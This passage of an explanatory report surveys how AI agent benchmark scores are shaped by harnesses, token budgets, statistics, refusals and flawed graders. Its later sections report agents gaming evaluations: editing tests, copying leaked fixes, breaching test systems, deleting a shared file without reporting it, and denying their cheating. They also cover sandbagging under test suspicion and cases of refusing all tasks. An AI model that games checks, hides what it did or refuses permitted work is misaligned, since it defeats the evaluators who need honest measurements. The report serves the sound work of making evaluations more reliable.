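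The finding therefore changes the values of some old horizons and the meaning of the unit, but hardly changes the values of recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, only that every doubling represents the same improvement.

They also found that METR's curve may track general ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion to minutes is wrong. Their second version gives each AI an ability score based on all its results, without converting the score to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Some agreement is expected, since both use the same runs and the rescaling brings them as close together as possible. But the scores matched METR's horizons better than the new version's own horizons did.

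Nobody knows how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours, the longest task length the earlier set covers. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one. For example, if difficulty barely rises between 20 and 60 hours, a small improvement could take an agent's horizon from 20 hours to 60. The horizons from the November update are in about this range, so repeating the analysis on the new tasks would show how much improvement the latest doublings represent.

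In some fields, human time may predict difficulty too poorly for a horizon to be useful. When METR applied the method to other kinds of tasks, it excluded from the main analysis any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. At a β of 0.25, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of less than three minutes, and would still complete 20% of tasks that take people about 93 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and success on video understanding, and that another team found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

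### How far can the trend be extended?

METR describes the growth of horizons as exponential. In its original study, which covered models released up to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects a trend that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing.

That supports the exponential as a description of the past. Moss fitted four plausible trend shapes to the data from Time Horizon 1.1 and found that they described it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as whether developers can keep increasing the computing power they use for training.

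Even if growth stays exponential, small differences in the doubling time change a forecast a lot. With a doubling time of 110 days, horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years. A doubling time 10% shorter gives about 166-fold growth, and one 10% longer gives about 65-fold. So ErnestScribbler's result that the doubling time moves by less than 10% is reassuring about past growth, but still leaves a wide range for a two-year forecast.

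## How far does a score depend on the harness, the budget and chance?

A benchmark score depends on the model, harness, tools, budget and number of attempts, so it describes the whole configuration. Chance makes the score less certain, especially when the benchmark has few tasks.

### Do models do better in their makers' harnesses?

Anthropic and OpenAI build harnesses for their own models, so those models may work best in them. *AgencyBench* tested this on some of its 138 tasks, which are grouped into 32 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent builds a board game and adds features in five steps. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls on average, and another model simulates a user and reports which criteria the agent has missed.

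The team ran six models on ten of the scenarios in three harnesses. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

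The team calls this a home-field advantage, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's, a difference that could easily be chance with ten scenarios. MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6 also did better in Anthropic's harness, so part of Opus 4.5's gain may come from a good harness.

WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine the command line with graphical applications, gives stronger evidence. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes its official results for two models in four harnesses. The harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and two from other developers.

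| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its maker's harness and by far the worst in the rival's. A comparison in Claude Code alone would put Opus 4.7 ahead by 26 points, while one in Codex CLI alone would put it behind by 22. In OpenClaw, the two models are almost level.

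METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct with Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. In Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several actions before the harness carries out the best one. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

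METR also looked for technical faults on tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harness, and corrected some scores. Because it checked only those tasks, any resulting bias would favour Claude Code and Codex. This makes their lack of an advantage more convincing.

The two studies therefore disagree about Opus 4.5. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its own tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. AgencyBench simulates a user, which is closer to normal use and could explain part of the gain. AgencyBench's own harness may also be weaker than ReAct. Running all these harnesses on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

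### What can a better harness add?

Ma and colleagues built a harness that runs on top of Claude Code and splits the work among three roles, all played by the same model. A manager records what is finished and sets the next subtask. An executor carries out the subtask with a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the environment but not change it, checks the result before the manager records it as done. In the `wxlog` job, the auditor could catch a wrong record length before the agent built on it.

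In one WeaveBench task, plain Claude Code retried an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the new harness, the score rose to 0.92. The manager recorded the failure and the missing evidence, and later executors went straight to that evidence.

| Benchmark and model | Original set-up | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
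| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not reported |

The first two comparisons are the fairest because both set-ups used the same model and Claude Code. On OSWorld 2.0, the original set-up took single actions, while the new one combined work on the screen with the command line, which may explain part of the gain. The numbers of completed tasks are also small. Qwen 3.7-Plus went from three to nine out of 108, and Opus 4.7 from seven to 12 out of 34.

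Even the type of user account can affect a score. Ma and colleagues gave their WeaveBench agents administrator rights, while the official runs used an ordinary account, so their 51.8% for Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code is not comparable with the official 41.2% for Opus 4.7.

Results on 17 WeaveBench game tasks suggest that the extra tokens can't explain all of the gains. With the new harness, Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809 while its token use fell from 16.5 to 11.1 million per task. Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 0.524 to 0.733, above Opus 4.7's score in plain Claude Code, but used 34.3 million tokens per task.

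A better harness doesn't always make such a large difference. On HandsOffBench, it added only seven percentage points. Ma and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks where the agent has to keep track of many connected changes, and smaller gains, or even losses, on some short analytical tasks. An auditor can detect a wrong calculation but can't give the model a skill it lacks.

### How much does the token limit matter?

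The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range is easier than many real networks because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts.

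The table combines that April 2026 evaluation with two later publications from the AI Security Institute, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institute wrote the second with CAISI, its American counterpart.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete solutions in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
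| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not reported | 6 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

These averages apply only at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its average. A smaller budget can hide differences between models. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so the two would have received the same score if the test had stopped both at step 11.

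The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular studied how token budgets affect success on shorter security tasks. They report in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the token limit raised success rates on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

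Extra tokens don't always help. When METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI and Irregular therefore recommend that evaluators publish their limits and check whether success is still rising at those limits.

A low token limit can also be deliberate. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons for security work, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take people at least eight hours. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

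Runs with the same token limit can differ widely in cost. A 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.6 run, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three budgets. With the small budget, each attempt costs $2 and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $20. With the medium budget, each attempt costs $6 and five succeed, for $12 per success. With the large budget, each attempt costs $15 and six succeed, for $25 per success. The medium budget is the best value, although the large one shows more of what the agent can do.

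### What is left to compare when every run succeeds?

The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6-Sol failed every time.

To tell which of the two Astra models is better, we therefore have to compare time and cost instead of success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, about a third of its median.

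Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy still had no security team watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of how the models do against hardened networks that nobody is watching, but not of how they would do against people who respond to an attack.

### How uncertain is a score on 50 tasks?

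Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and solves 25. If the tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, the standard error of the 50% score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%, so the agent's true success rate on this kind of work could be anywhere in that range.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, because differences in task difficulty affect both. Suppose one solves 27 of the 50 tasks and the other 22. Both solve the same 18, the first alone solves nine more, and the second alone solves four more. The gap is 10 points, with an interval of about ±14 points. If they had earned the same scores on separate sets of 50 tasks, the interval would be about ±20 points. Both intervals include zero, so the agents could be equally good.

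Running the same tasks again helps less than adding new ones. The squared standard error has two parts:

B / T + W / (T × R),

where T is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. B is the variance in the true success rate from one task to another, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second part.

GPT-5 solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours every time, a third never and a third sometimes. This gives realistic values for B and W. If GPT-5 had an even chance of solving each task in the last group, B would be 1/6 and W would be 1/12. The table shows the resulting intervals.

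| Design | Total runs | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 50 tasks, six runs each | 300 | ±11.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±11.3 points |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | ±5.7 points |

Running 100 tasks once gives a more precise score than running 50 tasks any number of times. Repeated runs still help measure how reliable an agent is on a particular task. Closely related tasks, such as SRE-Bench's many builds of one program, add less information than the formula suggests.

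Published intervals can be wide even on larger benchmarks. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. AISI resamples both the tasks and the runs, so its intervals include uncertainty from both.

A cyber range is the extreme case, with one task and many runs. Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs in April, and a newer version solved it in six of ten. If both versions had the same 45% chance per run, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first reported two successes in ten runs for GPT-5.5. In its May post, AISI reported three and did not explain the change. Differences this small should not decide which model ranks higher.

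GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are more informative, but an agent with a true success rate of 78% on that network would still have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. More runs would narrow the estimate for Zero Energy, but only tests on other networks could show how well the ability carries over. The April version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" three times but couldn't complete AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower. AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons because it has too few of them.

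### Refusals and crashes as missing data

When a model refuses a task or the testing system crashes, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the work, so the score depends on how the benchmark counts such runs. An agent that solves 20 of 50 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 10 scores 40% if the benchmark counts refusals as failures and 50% if it excludes them.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
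|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Count them as failures | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Count them as successes, as an upper limit | 30 / 50 | 60% |

Excluding refusals gives a fair estimate of ability only if the agent would have done about as well on the refused tasks as on the others. If it refuses mostly hard tasks, the 50% is too high. This happened on SRE-Bench, where GPT-6-Astra's refusals removed its weakest domain. Publishing the number of refusals lets readers calculate all three scores.

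Evaluators can also prevent some missing results. To reduce refusals, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the closed US models they compared with Kimi K3. The resulting scores measure what the models are capable of, but the public uses versions with the safeguards on.

Crashes need a different rule because whether they count as failures should depend on what caused them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Its success rate is 100% without that run and 92% if the run counts as a failure. Excluding the run is reasonable because the agent didn't cause the problem. But if an agent crashes its own environment by filling the disk, the crash should count as a failure.

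A low score that includes refusals can mean either that a model can't do the work or that it won't. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, measured the two separately on 20 web-security tests. They then calculated a utility score:

utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate).

The last column of the table gives the approximate proficiency implied by the other two. The models are older ones.

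| Model | Refusal rate | Utility | Implied proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | Can't be calculated |

The first three models are about equally proficient, but their utility ranges from 13% to 74%. Nemotron Super and GPT-5.2 both have a utility near zero, Nemotron Super because it could hardly do the work, though it rarely refused, and GPT-5.2 because it refused everything. Jones and colleagues add that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more useful to security teams because it attempts these tasks, but that this also increases the risk of misuse.

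## Can an agent score without doing the work?

An agent can sometimes score without doing the work, and sometimes an agent that does the work gets no credit. The table shows five ways a score for the `wxlog` job could be wrong. Only reward hacking comes from what the agent does during the run, since the other problems exist before the run starts.

| Problem | How it could happen with `wxlog` | The score is |
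|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | The original source code is still in the container | Too high |
| Grader too lenient | The tests accept an empty `findings.json` | Too high |
| Grader too strict | The tests accept "0.1 °C" as the unit but reject "tenths of a degree" | Too low |
| Contamination | The source code of `wxlog` was in the model's training data | Too high |
| Reward hacking | The agent changes the tests so that they always report success | Too high |

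### Valid tasks and valid checks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for problems like these, which separates two conditions. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Source code left in the `wxlog` container breaks this condition, because the agent can copy the format without analysing the program. **Outcome validity** means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded, so a test that accepts an empty file breaks it.

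To keep tasks valid, developers should remove everything left over from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, supply a reference solution and look into surprising results in trial runs. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible to complete, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

The items for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If the grader searches the agent's reply for the correct answer, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader checks the final state of the environment, it should also check that the agent changed nothing outside the task. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known weaknesses and statistical uncertainty.

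Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to write the checklist, then applied it to ten of them. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows the errors they measured in five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
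| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignored irrelevant extra content and accepted some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

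τ-bench simulates customer service. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checked only that the bookings were unchanged, so an agent that returned nothing passed. Its 38% beat the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent before release is very cheap and would have exposed the fault.

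Zhu and colleagues list this fault under both conditions, because an agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules and the grader can't distinguish a refusal from silence.

The table's figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting each benchmark's flaw, not how much real agents gained from it. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from existing agents' work, so they are better evidence that published scores were wrong.

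A small scoring error can change a ranking when many agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a certain command without checking that the command had run, which inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. For another, agents passed every trial run, which led the team to discover that agents could reach the target server by an unintended route. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

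### Leaked answers and contamination

An agent can find a leaked answer in the environment's files or on the internet. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's version history. If it had failed those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%.

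Cheating often has a much smaller effect on scores. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating. On the 40 Cybench tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using an answer from the internet, and one such case for o3. On two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one Cybench answer in a configuration file the agent could read.

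CAISI calls such leaks "solution contamination". They differ from training-data contamination because a model can find a leaked answer even to a task written after the model's release.

Training contamination is harder to measure because there is usually no uncontaminated copy of the model for comparison. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects that model developers also use for training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce original fixes from the benchmark. This shows that the models had seen benchmark material in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

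OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct fixes, often because the tests required details the task description didn't mention. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, since o3 could solve them. (Wang and colleagues describe the audit as finding tests that accept wrong fixes, which is the opposite error.)

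Overly strict tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while an equally capable model that doesn't will fail. A gain of a few points near the top of such a benchmark may therefore come from better memory of the fixes rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for this reason.

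### How much can reward hacking change a result?

In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR (2026) from getting a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

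| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

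Agents try to cheat more often than they succeed. All 14 models in one of CAISI's analyses tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests in some runs, but the benchmark restores the test files before grading. The most successful cheating CAISI found on that benchmark was by o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks with code written to satisfy the tests rather than fix the bug, raising its score by about one percentage point.

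AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that isn't the target. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI suggests that the details of each model's training matter more than its general ability.

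A faulty task can also lead to cheating. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat in ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

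Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Cheating rate |
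|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ a lot, as Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash do.

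These rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Gray Swan's definition is broader than reward hacking, since it includes the agent that deleted the shared file, which did harm but didn't fool a grader. Cheating rates also depend on the task, and METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence them. A model with a rate of 0.8% here could cheat more often on a benchmark with harder tasks or weaker protection against cheating.

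Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Audits and repairs in 2026

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search for flaws in a benchmark before anyone runs models on it. The coding agent studies how the benchmark calculates scores, looks for eight common types of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The flaws include poor separation between the grader and the agent being tested, answers that the tested agent can access, and model judges that follow instructions hidden in the tested agent's work.

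BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. It got a nearly perfect score on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

This result shows what is possible rather than what agents usually do. BenchJack is designed to find flaws and can study the grader's code in advance, while an agent in a normal run is trying to do the task and may never see the grader. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. However, Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that the older models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of some evaluation runs, so a harmless flaw can become serious when a new model arrives.

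BenchJack can also repair the flaws it finds by alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds. The main weakness of this evidence is that BenchJack both guided the repairs and tested them, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

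Some benchmark developers have changed their designs. The CVE-Bench team released a new version after finding more loopholes that models could use, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, applied the checklist from the start. Because trial runs on unmodified research code had exposed shortcuts, the final version keeps the test data away from the agent, has a second agent calculate the score, and has a third check every run for cheating. Its developers name the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap.

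Replacing a flawed benchmark may help only briefly. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well.

### What the defences cost

**Hidden tests.** An agent can't copy or edit tests it can't reach, but these tests can still require details missing from the instructions, as in SWE-bench Verified. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set up programming tasks in which cheating was easy and compared several ways to detect it. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

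Model judges have more trouble with long runs. Meta's HackBench contains records of 169 research runs in which an agent cheated. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the runs average 264 commands, and the judge has to find the cheating, which is typically in only one of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 0.65, and most of the others scored below 0.53. The researchers inserted the cheating in 128 of the runs, so the results may differ for cheating that arises naturally.

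People therefore still have to check runs flagged for possible cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on the final scores. Cheating that isn't flagged still counts as success. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because of this review, set-up work and technical faults.

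Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This removes the need for a judge, but only for the planted shortcuts. The benchmark is useful for comparing how readily models cheat, but it can't show that a particular high score was achieved without cheating.

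Gray Swan, METR and the SRE-Bench team keep tasks private to limit contamination, but this means outsiders can't check them. Zhu and colleagues could find the faults in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer because both were public. Privacy also doesn't prevent reward hacking. On CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the effect the grader checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. A reasonable compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the rest private, so that outsiders can inspect the design and developers can compare scores on the two sets.

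A model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended. But new tasks cost money, they stop being new once a later model trains on them, and scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare. An agent may also find the answer online during the run, for example if a security puzzle comes from last month's contest, so developers have to restrict internet access as well. That can stop agents from installing software they need, which is why CAISI had left access on in SWE-bench Verified.

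### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes its score harder to interpret. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research tested the same model for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. According to Forkast, the model tried to work out the purpose of one test, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring. Suspicion can change a model's behaviour in ways that neither the model nor the tester intends. If a model holds back, its capability score is only a lower limit on what it can do. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would cheat more in real use than its measured cheating rate suggests. METR says it could become more worried if future models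 showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

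## Do the scores predict performance in real work?

An agent that earns its score honestly on a fair task may still not perform as well in work outside the benchmark. A benchmark task usually has clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by asking experts to review work that passed a benchmark's tests. Companies have also started to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' everyday work.

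### Would a project accept the work?

METR reports that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program graded it. This 2025 comparison covered one model and 18 programming tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The tasks were large, and the original human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average.

METR (2026) published a bigger study of SWE-bench Verified in March. Four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

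The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The table shows the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much faster the test score rose per year.

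| Analysis | Gap (percentage points) | Difference in yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 | 9.6 |
| Without adjusting for the human baseline | 34.9 | 15.5 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 |

The gap appears in every version of the analysis, but the difference in growth appears only in some, so the study is only weak evidence that test scores are rising faster than the quality of the work.

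A higher score can bring little practical benefit. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the improvement was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that failed only on code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

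METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a good fix. With only 27 problems, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%, so this result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's main result changed little when it corrected for the error it found.

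The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the reviews were lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers not to reject patches for missing tests.

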